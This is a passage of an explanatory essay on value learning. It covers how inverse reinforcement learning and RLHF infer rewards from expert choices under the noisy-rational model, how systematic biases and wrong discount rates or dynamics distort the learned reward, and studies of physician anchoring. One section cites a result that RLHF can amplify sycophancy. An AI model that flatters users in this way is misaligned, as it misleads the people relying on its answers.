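# What research on expert error implies for rationality assumptions in value learning

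## How objectives are inferred from expert choices

Value learning means inferring a person's objectives from their behaviour or stated preferences so that a machine can pursue them. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. It exists because most goals are hard to write down; nobody can list in advance everything that makes a drive safe, a medical treatment sensible or an answer helpful. But people who do these things well leave a record of choices, and a program can infer from that record a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score representing what the person wants.

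Inferring objectives from experts' choices requires a theory of how people choose, including how they err. Most methods assume that people err at random around the best option, and err less when more is at stake. Research on doctors, judges and other experts casts doubt on this assumption, because many of the errors it documents are biased in one direction, such as towards an early impression or a local custom. Whether this bias invalidates the inference or only makes it less precise depends on the exact assumption and where it enters the calculation.

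### Why infer a reward instead of copying

Instead of inferring an objective, a program can learn to predict what the expert would do in each situation and copy it. This works as long as new situations resemble old ones. A program that has memorised a taxi driver's turns in Pittsburgh cannot use them to find its way around Cleveland, whereas a program that scores routes on time, safety and fuel can plan a route on any map. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, say the reason to infer a reward is that designers do not necessarily know the environment in which the machine will have to act. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who helped found the field, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

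Inferring an expert's objective might also allow a machine to outperform the expert, whereas a machine that only copies the expert inherits the expert's mistakes. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) states that, to do this, the learner must be able to work out the demonstrator's intentions despite the poor performance. According to the same paper, standard methods do not achieve this on their own because they look for a reward that justifies the behaviour, including its mistakes.

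Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared copying expert answers with training on a reward inferred from them, using a small language model. With 4,000 example answers, the model trained only by copying beat its original version in 79.0% of the contests that had a winner. Adding training on a reward inferred from the same examples raised this to 85.8%, so copying had left some information in the examples unused. Training on the inferred reward alone gave 72.1%. With 500 examples, the inferred reward alone did somewhat better than copying alone (64.6% against 57.9%). However, the "expert" was another language model, GPT-5.1, and a third model judged the contests, so the result has little bearing on human experts and their errors.

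### Demonstrations and comparisons

Researchers infer reward functions from choices in two main ways. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations of behaviour, while preference learning uses comparisons, such as which of two answers a person prefers. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the IRL problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

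Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has been applied to real taxi drivers. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and gave each count a weight in the reward. They then adjusted the weights until the predicted counts matched the observed ones, raising the weight on motorway when drivers used more of it than predicted and lowering the weight on hard left turns when drivers made fewer than predicted. On test trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable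 Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, later extended the approach to road networks with hundreds of millions of states.

Rewards can also be inferred from hospital records. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) inferred a reward from intensive-care decisions at a Boston hospital for 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped patients' vital signs and laboratory values into 200 typical states and treated each drug or intervention as an action. In their example, an inferred reward might show that doctors want to raise blood pressure and also keep fluid out of the lungs. They warn that inverse reinforcement learning methods assume near-optimal behaviour, and that poor decisions in the data can produce the wrong reward.

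Some tasks are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Most people can recognise a backflip, for example, but hardly anyone can steer a simulated robot through one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the robot to maximise it. About an hour of one person's feedback was enough to teach the robot a backflip. Language model developers adopted this method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

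Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a single formula covers both demonstrations and comparisons if each is treated as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two clips on the screen, but in a demonstration they are every course of action the expert could have taken, and the designer has to guess what those were. For example, if the designer's list includes a scan but the hospital has no scanner, the fitted reward will wrongly imply that the doctor dislikes scans.

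### The noisy-rational model

The formula that Jeon and colleagues use for both is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β r(a))

Here r(a) is the reward of option a. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities are found by computing exp(β r(a)) for every option and dividing each result by the total. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the expert chooses the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues also allow negative values of β, which describe someone who tends to pick the worst option.

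With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Christiano and colleagues liken it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the basis of the canonical reward model and as an approximation that often works well. It remains standard, and an October 2026 tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, teaches reward learning from the same equation.

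Suppose an expert meets the same pair of options many times and picks A 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1. Under the model the odds equal exp(β(r_A − r_B)), so β(r_A − r_B) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Other rates work the same way:

| Share of choices for A | Implied β(r_A − r_B) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

Under the Boltzmann model, how often an expert picks an option depends only on the product of β, which measures how reliably the expert chooses, and the difference in reward between the options. An expert with β = 1 who gains 1.10 more reward from A than from the alternative picks A 75% of the time, and so does an expert with β = 0.11 who gains 10 more. We therefore can't tell a careful expert with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference by their choices alone. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*,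 concludes that any claim about the right value of β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the reward. RLHF usually omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1. This is harmless if β is constant, but if it varies between experts or kinds of case, the fitted rewards will mix up how much experts care with how reliably they choose.

Data can still contradict the model. If the expert picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the two gaps of 1.10 add up to 2.20, and the expert should pick A over C 90% of the time. Cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, should occur only by chance. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do show such cycles, which can arise when a different attribute dominates each comparison.

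### Where the assumption came from

Psychologists in the 1920s were already modelling choice as noisy, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces today's models back to their work. In these models, each option has a hidden value, which the person perceives with some noise. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the relative chance of choosing A over B should not depend on what other options are available.

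Pitis shows how this leads to the exponential. Suppose the ratio of the probabilities of A and B depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a third option C, the ratio of A to B multiplied by the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C. Adding gaps must therefore multiply ratios, and the exponential is the only increasing function that does this. The argument needs at least three options. With two, any curve that rises with the gap satisfies Luce's rule, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the exponential for the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF.

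Luce's rule also has a known weakness when options are similar. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that the rule concerns discrete, distinct options, and real options often overlap. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The rule assigns about 91% of the probability to the paraphrased answer merely because it appears ten times.

Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way in 2008, for maximum-entropy IRL. Many patterns of driving would have matched the taxi drivers' average counts, so they chose the one that builds in no further preferences, which is the one with the greatest entropy. Under it, routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Jeon and colleagues offer a version for a person who settles for "good enough". If an observer knows only that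 this person falls short of the best reward by some average amount, the description of the choices that assumes the least beyond that is the noisy-rational one, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. Economists have also derived the formula from the assumption that attention takes effort.

The entropy arguments give a reasonable formula to assume when an observer knows only the average size of an expert's shortfall, but they are not evidence that experts err this way. If the observer also knew that the expert's errors lean towards one option, the same principle would yield a different formula.

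The model owes its popularity at least as much to convenience. If experts always chose the best option, one choice of A would imply that r_A is at least r_B, and one choice of B would imply the reverse. An expert who picks A 75 times out of 100 would then have to value the two exactly equally. Under the noisy-rational model, the 25 choices of B are mistakes and A is better. The model is also easy to fit. For problems like the taxi routes, where actions have predictable results, Ziebart and colleagues' fitting problem is convex, so step-by-step improvement cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most IRL algorithms assume perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality or a closely related model that also rewards randomness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges the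 formula's attractions but argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of their limitations.

### Random error, systematic error and the cost threshold

Systematic error leans in one direction, so it does not average out over many choices as random error does. Telling the two apart in a medical decision requires knowing what the right decision would be, which depends on values as well as facts.

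Take a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for suspected sepsis. Suppose a missed case is k times as bad as a false alarm, and the probability of sepsis is p. Holding back costs p × k on average, counting one false alarm as one unit. Treating costs 1 − p. Treatment is the better choice when pk exceeds 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which an expert with given values should act. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5%. When a doctor with a 10% threshold treats patients who are right at it, on average nine out of ten will not have sepsis. These false alarms follow from the doctor's values and are not evidence of error.

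The doctor may also misjudge the probability. If the doctor's estimates for patients with a true risk of 12% vary between 8% and 16%, some of them go untreated when they should be treated. Similar errors lead the doctor to treat some patients with a true risk of 9%, who should not be treated. These errors are random and fall on both sides of the 10% threshold. But the doctor might instead estimate every patient's risk at half its true value, perhaps after a run of false alarms. A patient with a true risk of 12% then seems to have a risk of 6%, and every patient with a true risk below 20% goes untreated. Observing more cases does not remove this bias, and an observer who allows only for random error will mistake it for less concern about missed cases.

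Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give an everyday example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows about the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. The noisy-rational model cannot represent this tendency, so it leaves open the possibility that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

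### What the assumption predicts about experts

The model predicts that experts make fewer errors as the stakes rise, which researchers can check against what experts do. An expert who picks the worse of two options 25% of the time would do so 10% of the time if the difference in reward doubled, and under 4% of the time if it tripled. "Stakes" here means the difference in reward between the options, given what the expert could know, rather than the seriousness of the situation. If treating a patient and waiting are equally good, the model predicts that the expert will choose each half the time, however deadly the disease.

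Christiano and colleagues had already departed from this prediction in 2017. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error does not disappear even when one clip is far better than the other. Under that assumption, the error rate never drops below 5%, and the product inferred from the expert who picks A 75% of the time is 1.25 instead of 1.10. They chose the 10% figure rather than measuring it from their raters, but early experiments had shown that changes of this sort helped.

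Errors should also be symmetric. The expert should choose each of two equally good options half the time, and should err equally often on cases equally far above and below the threshold. For the doctor with a threshold of 10%, if β is 3 and a false alarm still counts as one unit, the model predicts that the doctor will treat 18% of patients whose risk is 5% and fail to treat 18% of those whose risk is 15%. Checking this takes some independent knowledge of where the threshold lies, since symmetric errors might look lopsided if the threshold is misplaced.

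That difficulty makes the remaining prediction the most useful. Only rewards and β appear in the formula, so circumstances that don't affect which option is better should not affect the choice. The doctor's decision should not depend on the order in which they read the notes, what colleagues in the next county do or how many hours the shift has lasted. A defender of the model can fairly reply that β varies, and that tired doctors choose more noisily. But a lower β pulls every choice towards even odds. If β drops from 3 to 1, the doctor treats more of the low-risk patients (38% instead of 18%) and fewer of the high-risk ones (62% instead of 82%). If tired doctors treat fewer patients in both groups, a change in β cannot explain it.

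## How a wrong model of the expert becomes a wrong objective

When tired doctors treat fewer patients at every level of risk, something other than noise is biasing their decisions in one direction. If a learner (the program that fits the reward) uses a model of the doctors that omits this bias, it can account for the effect only through the reward. For two options, algebra shows which reward it will infer.

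### A push that the learner does not know about

Call the options A and B, and let Δ be the true difference in reward between them, so that A is better when Δ is positive. Under the noisy-rational model, the log-odds of choosing A (the natural logarithm of the odds) equal βΔ. Now add a push, b, that has nothing to do with how good the options are:

log-odds of A = βΔ + b

A negative b pushes the expert towards B. The learner assumes that b is zero, so it takes the log-odds it observes and divides them by β. As choices accumulate, its estimate converges on

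(βΔ + b) / β = Δ + b/β

The learner has counted the push as part of the reward.

Suppose β is 1, A is better by 0.5, and the push is −1. The log-odds of choosing A are then −0.5, so the expert picks A 38% of the time, instead of 62% without the push. The learner infers that A is worse by 0.5.

More data makes this worse, because the learner becomes more certain that B is better. The standard error of its estimate is 1/(β√(np(1 − p))), where n is the number of choices and p is the share that go to A. This is about 0.21 after 100 choices and 0.02 after 10,000. After 10 choices, there is a 13% chance that A is ahead by luck and the learner gets the sign right. After 100 choices, the chance is below 1%.

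A machine that acts on this estimate does worse than the expert it learned from. The expert picks the worse option 62% of the time and loses an average of 0.31 of reward per choice, while the machine picks the worse option every time and loses 0.5. So whether a machine can outperform the expert by inferring a reward depends on which errors the expert makes.

The sign flips only if the push opposes the true preference and is larger than βΔ. With β at 1 and a push of −1, four different true preferences give these results:

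| True difference, A minus B | Inferred difference | Squared error | Machine picks | Reward lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | B | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 | B | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | A | 0 |

The reversals happen only when the two options are fairly close in value, and the machine never loses more than |b|/β on one choice between them. But the losses can add up. A reward function usually applies the same weights to many situations, so if doctors in one clinic avoid scans out of habit, the learner may give scans a negative weight and apply it to patients for whom a scan matters much more.

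A more reliable expert does not always reduce the error. If the push adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the error shrinks as β grows. But if the expert consistently undervalues A's reward by 1, the log-odds are β(Δ − 1), and the inferred difference is too low by 1 whatever the value of β.

A push that changes direction does much less harm. If the push is +1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, the expert picks A 60% of the time, and the learner infers a difference of 0.40 instead of 0.5. The learner underestimates the preference, but the machine still picks A.

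The choices may give no sign that anything is wrong. If there are many options and each has its own fixed push, the expert's choices fit the noisy-rational formula perfectly, with b/β added to each option's reward. They pass the consistency check on A, B and C, and they contain no more cycles than chance would produce. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) similarly argues that a biased user of an AI system in one environment can behave identically to an unbiased user in a rescaled one.

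The same thing happens with the doctor who halves every estimate of sepsis risk, and so treats only patients whose true risk is above 20%. A learner given the true risks will infer that a missed case is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, when the doctor considers it 9 times as bad. A machine with accurate risk estimates and this inferred reward would leave a patient with a 15% risk untreated. By the doctor's values, if a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1.35 without treatment and 0.85 with it.

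### When a small error in the model stays small

Nobody will ever have an exact model of how a person chooses, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only a slightly wrong reward. Hong and colleagues proved two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. In both, they measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's behaviour, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as its predictions get worse. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

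The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of possible rewards allows.

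Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The recorded choice is 1, so the learner concludes that the person values high numbers. The person actually values low numbers but is strongly drawn to a range around 1, which is so narrow that the bias hardly changes their overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. Such a person would also rarely choose a number in that range, so the recorded choice is not typical of them.

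The encouraging theorem requires both the person's behaviour and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly speaking, an action that loses favour as a parameter rises cannot regain it as the parameter rises further. The theorem then states that

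expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence here is the one at the true reward, averaged over the situations that the person actually gets into.

Given the true reward, the wrong model predicts the expert's choices less well than the expert's real probabilities would, and the KL divergence measures that shortfall per choice. The learner picks a different reward because it fits better, but the improvement can't exceed the shortfall. Since the curve bends by at least c, a best-fitting reward at distance d from the true one must improve the fit by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence, which gives the bound.

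The worked example satisfies the theorem and still gets the sign wrong. Take Δ as the parameter, and suppose that it must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The expert picks A 38% of the time, and the model, given the true reward, predicts 62%. The divergence is

0.38 ln(0.38/0.62) + 0.62 ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.12

In a choice between two options, the curve's curvature is p(1 − p). Its lowest value in this range is about 0.149, for the biased expert. The bound on the squared error is therefore 2/0.149 × 0.12, or about 1.6, and the actual squared error is 1.0. The short argument above needs only the assumed model's curve, for which c is 0.235, so the bound tightens to 1.04.

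So the theorem's bound is nearly exact here, but it limits only the size of the error. The squared error would have to be below 0.25 to guarantee the right sign of Δ. Even the tighter bound ensures this only if the divergence is below about 0.03, and the actual divergence is about four times that. The bound also loosens quickly when stronger preferences are possible. If Δ can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c drops to 0.0066, and the same divergence allows a squared error of 37.

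The bound is linear in the sense that the squared error is at most proportional to the divergence. Cutting the divergence to a hundredth of its size therefore cuts the upper bound on the error itself only to a tenth.

### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues applied the encouraging theorem to two systematic errors. One is a false belief about what actions lead to, such as overestimating one's control over events. The other is short-sightedness, which they represent with the discount rate, γ. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now, so a short-sighted person has a lower γ. In both cases, the KL divergence is at most some multiple of the size of the error.

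Those multiples can be huge. For false beliefs it is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

One of their tests uses five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount rate of 0.98, which gives a multiple of 100,000. A false belief that shifts probabilities by a total of only 0.01 could then produce a divergence of up to 1,000, far too large for the bound on the reward to be useful. The corollary shows that the divergence vanishes as the false belief does, but experiments are needed to find out how fast it shrinks in practice.

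The experiments were reassuring. In the first set, a simulated person crosses a small grid towards a goal worth 3, with lava traps on the way and a closer resting place worth 1. The person slips in an unintended direction on 30% of moves. The learner has to infer the value of the goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal when the resting place was safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the resting place. On all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the learner's model and the person's actual behaviour, and small divergences gave small errors.

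The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. The results were similar for simulated pilots who misjudged their engines and for pilots who were still learning to play.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people and trained a single policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers built the assumed model by blending this human policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position fell smoothly as the share of human behaviour in the model increased.

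This is evidence that better models of people lead to better learned rewards, but the test was easy. Every blend lies on a straight line to the true human policy, so a designer can't construct the blends without already having that policy. Pooling ten people into one policy also hides how they differ. The learner also had only one number to infer, which matters a great deal.

### Which errors each model tolerates

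Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred reward by how policies compare under it. Their weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. They mainly study how much misspecification each model of human choice tolerates, that is, how far people's actual way of choosing can differ from the model before the inferred reward fails a standard. They assume unlimited data, so none of the failures they find comes from having seen too few choices.

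The noisy-rational model meets the weaker standard of identifying the best policies if the expert takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every situation. The errors can be systematic and don't have to follow the exponential formula. In the worked example, a push of −0.4 leaves the expert picking A 52% of the time, and the learner correctly infers that A is better. With a push of −1, the expert picks B more often and the inference fails.

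This gives a test for evidence about real experts. If a bias makes doctors pick the wrong treatment more often, but still less than half the time for each type of patient, it will not by itself change which treatment the learned objective ranks highest. The ranking will change if the bias makes the wrong treatment their usual choice for some type of patient. "Type of patient" must cover everything that bears on the decision, since a doctor can be right about most patients and wrong about nearly all of the borderline ones.

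Under the stronger standard, which requires the full ranking of policies to be correct, the noisy-rational model can be wrong only about the value of β. The full ranking matters when the best policy isn't available, for example when a hospital has run out of the best drug and the machine has to choose between the second and third best.

The optimality model assumes that experts always choose a best option. It is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker standard, because a single mistake makes a bad option look as good as the best one. Skalse and Abate rank the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, between the other two in robustness.

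None of the three is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics (the probabilities of each action's outcomes). In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought that if the assumed discount rate and dynamics were nearly right, the inferred reward would presumably be nearly right too, but they left the question for later work. A year later, they proved that there is no such guarantee.

### Why nearly right can be badly wrong

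To study small errors, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance called STARC to measure how different two rewards are. STARC ignores any change to a reward that leaves its ranking of policies intact. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and usually about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

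They proved that if the assumed discount rate differs at all from the true one, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. This holds for all three standard models in every environment where actions have consequences. It matters in practice because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and designers often pick a value somewhat arbitrarily.

The proof relies on changes to the reward that cancel out. Suppose a doctor can discharge a patient today, or order a scan and discharge the patient tomorrow. The learner assumes the doctor has a discount factor of 0.95 per day. Now add 95 to the reward for ordering the scan, and subtract 100 from the reward for the discharge that follows it. The loss of 100 tomorrow counts as a loss of 95 today, so the two changes cancel. They don't affect the choices of anyone with that discount factor, so a learner that assumes it cannot infer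 from those choices whether the changes are part of the reward.

But suppose the true rate is 0.94. The loss then counts as only 94, and the gain and loss together add 1 to the value of the scan. If discharging the patient today was really better by 0.5, the altered reward makes the scan better by 0.5. Bringing the two rates closer together doesn't solve this, because a larger gain and loss can make up for the smaller gap.

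A wrong model of the dynamics causes the same problem. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. One reward function might give 1 for all three moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. On the slippery floor, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under either function, so an expert's choices there cannot distinguish the two. On a firm floor, the first function favours moving right and the second penalises it.

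A further theorem applies to any small difference in behaviour. Someone who very slightly prefers A behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers B, though their rewards rank the options in opposite orders. A tiny error in the model, or in the estimate of how often the expert takes each action, can therefore reverse the inferred ranking. Ruling out very small rewards does not help, because adding rewards that cancel out can make the total reward function large while leaving the person nearly indifferent.

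### Why the two groups disagree

Both groups are right about what they proved, but they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which rules out cancelling payments. In their grid test only the value of the goal is unknown, so the learner cannot infer a payment of 95. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and they object that in most real problems several rewards fit the data equally well. The hospital example shows why that matters. The ambiguity is harmless if the learner has the right discount rate, because all the candidate rewards then lead to the same behaviour, but they no longer do if the rate is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that even a correct model cannot guarantee good behaviour in a new environment, for much the same reason.

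Their second objection is to strong log-concavity, which they call opaque and mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple example that violates it, a grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. But they report that many natural biases satisfied the condition in their experiments. A choice between two options satisfies it whenever rewards are bounded, as in the worked example. It is harder to predict whether tasks with many steps will satisfy it, because a change in the reward can make a new route worthwhile.

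The groups also measure error differently. All four rows of the earlier table have a squared error of 1, although the machine picks the wrong option in the first two and the right one in the last two. STARC gives the first two rows a distance of 1 and the last two a distance of 0. This supports Skalse and Abate's argument that squared distance is a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to act on. But STARC ignores the size of a preference, so reversing a difference of 0.001 also counts as a distance of 1, even though the machine would lose almost nothing. For an expert's close calls, the reward lost per choice is more informative than either measure.

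Hong and colleagues considered judging rewards by performance but decided against it because, for almost any small disagreement between two rewards, someone could devise an environment that magnifies it. So neither group offers a guarantee for a machine that might be used in any environment.

The remaining disagreement is about how much worst cases matter. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of contrived rewards is enough for a model to fail their test, and that a model that fails might still work for most rewards. For example, a learner that prefers simple rewards would be unlikely to come up with payments of 95 and −100 that cancel. They also note in their 2023 paper that the result about discount rates no longer holds if the reward is known to depend on just one event.

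How worrying their results are therefore depends on how much freedom the designer gives the reward. A hospital that infers one number, such as how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, is close to the setting of Hong and colleagues. A large neural network that can give any score to any sequence of events is closer to the setting of Skalse and Abate, and many rewards will fit its data, so its designers can't easily check which one it has learned. The theory doesn't protect the learner from an expert with a push of −1 in either setting. The bound of Hong and colleagues holds even though the inferred reward has the wrong sign, and the expert fails the condition of Skalse and Abate by not choosing the better option more often.

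### Theory from 2026

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that fitting the wrong model to comparisons between answers can produce rewards that favor the opposite kind of answer from the comparisons themselves. It constructs a case with four answers of two kinds, which come up at different rates, and preferences that no set of Bradley-Terry rewards can reproduce. By the paper's measure, people's comparisons favor one kind, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards favor the other on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not fix the reversal. The case is artificial and doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

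*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies comparisons in which nobody can fully observe the state, such as a patient's true condition. It derives a bound on how much wrong beliefs about the hidden state bias the reward. With suitable tuning, this bound shrinks with the square root of the error in the beliefs, so halving it requires reducing that error to a quarter. Hong and colleagues' result on false beliefs gives the same rate once their bound on the squared error is converted into a bound on the error itself. Both results support the view that better models lead to better rewards, though the improvement is slow.

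The most encouraging result comes from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the ambiguity by watching the expert perform the same task under different dynamics. In the hospital example, if the discharge came two days after the scan instead of one, the payments of 95 and −100 would no longer cancel, and the doctor's choices would show whether they were part of the reward. Earlier work found that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to remove the ambiguity. The paper adds a method for choosing which dynamics to show the expert next, and in simulations it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

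They also measure success by how well a machine performs with the inferred reward, which avoids the objection to squared distance. If the expert doesn't behave as assumed, for instance because the learner has the wrong β, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour, so a slightly imperfect expert adds only a small error. This is much closer to the optimism of Hong and colleagues than to the warnings of Skalse and Abate, but the reward must be a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows. The learner must also know the dynamics, and someone must be able to change them. A robotics laboratory can do this easily by swapping a heavy object for a light one, but it is much harder for a hospital.

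More data doesn't remove the extra error either. Their performance measure gives some credit for randomness, and by that measure the expert in the worked example falls short by 0.12, which equals the KL divergence. A machine that acts on the inferred reward of −0.5 with the same randomness as the expert also picks A 38% of the time, so it falls short by 0.12 too. The guarantee limits how much larger the machine's error can be than the expert's, but correcting the error requires knowing the direction and size of the expert's bias.

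## Anchoring on early information

Researchers have measured both the direction and the size of one bias, anchoring, in working experts. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to one piece of information, often the first to arrive, and to adjust too little for what comes later. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had volunteers spin a rigged wheel of fortune and then estimate what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Volunteers whose wheel stopped at 65 gave higher estimates than those whose wheel stopped at a low number. The wheel had no bearing on the right answer, so under the noisy-rational model it should not have affected the estimates.

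### Triage notes and lung clots

A patient with heart failure who arrives at an emergency department short of breath may have a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that can kill, even though heart failure is the more obvious explanation. In US Veterans Affairs hospitals, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit before a doctor sees the patient. Some notes give only "shortness of breath", while others also mention heart failure.

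Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, used this difference to look for anchoring. They examined 108,019 visits between 2011 and 2018 by veterans who all had heart failure and were all short of breath. The note named heart failure in 4.1% of the visits. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found:

| Outcome | Note names heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% interval) |
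|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes from arrival to test, if tested | 90.4 | 74.9 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

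When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for clots and took longer to test the rest. But over the next 30 days, doctors found clots about equally often whether or not the note had mentioned heart failure, which suggests that they missed some clots at first and found them later.

The evidence for missed clots rests on few cases. Among patients whose note named heart failure, doctors diagnosed 43 clots within 30 days, only 2 of them in the emergency department. Among other patients, they diagnosed 231 of 1,081 clots (21%) in the emergency department. If the true share were 21% in both groups, a count of 2 or fewer out of 43 would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

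A change in β does not easily explain the pattern either. A lower β would have raised the rate of clot testing towards 50%, whereas it fell. A higher β would fit both that fall and the rise in blood tests for heart failure. But doctors who choose more reliably should catch more of the clots worth testing for, and these doctors caught fewer.

### Whether the patients were comparable

The patients whose notes from nurses named heart failure differed medically from the others. Seth Walsh-Blackmore, reviewing the study for the medical site JournalFeed, pointed out that 43.6% of them had been admitted for heart failure in the previous year, against 25.5% of the others. The first group was also less likely to have a fast heart rate (13.7% against 21.2%) or recent cancer, both of which make a clot more likely. A sensible doctor would test such patients less often. Walsh-Blackmore added that some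 of the tests the study counted as clot tests, such as a chest scan with contrast dye, have other uses.

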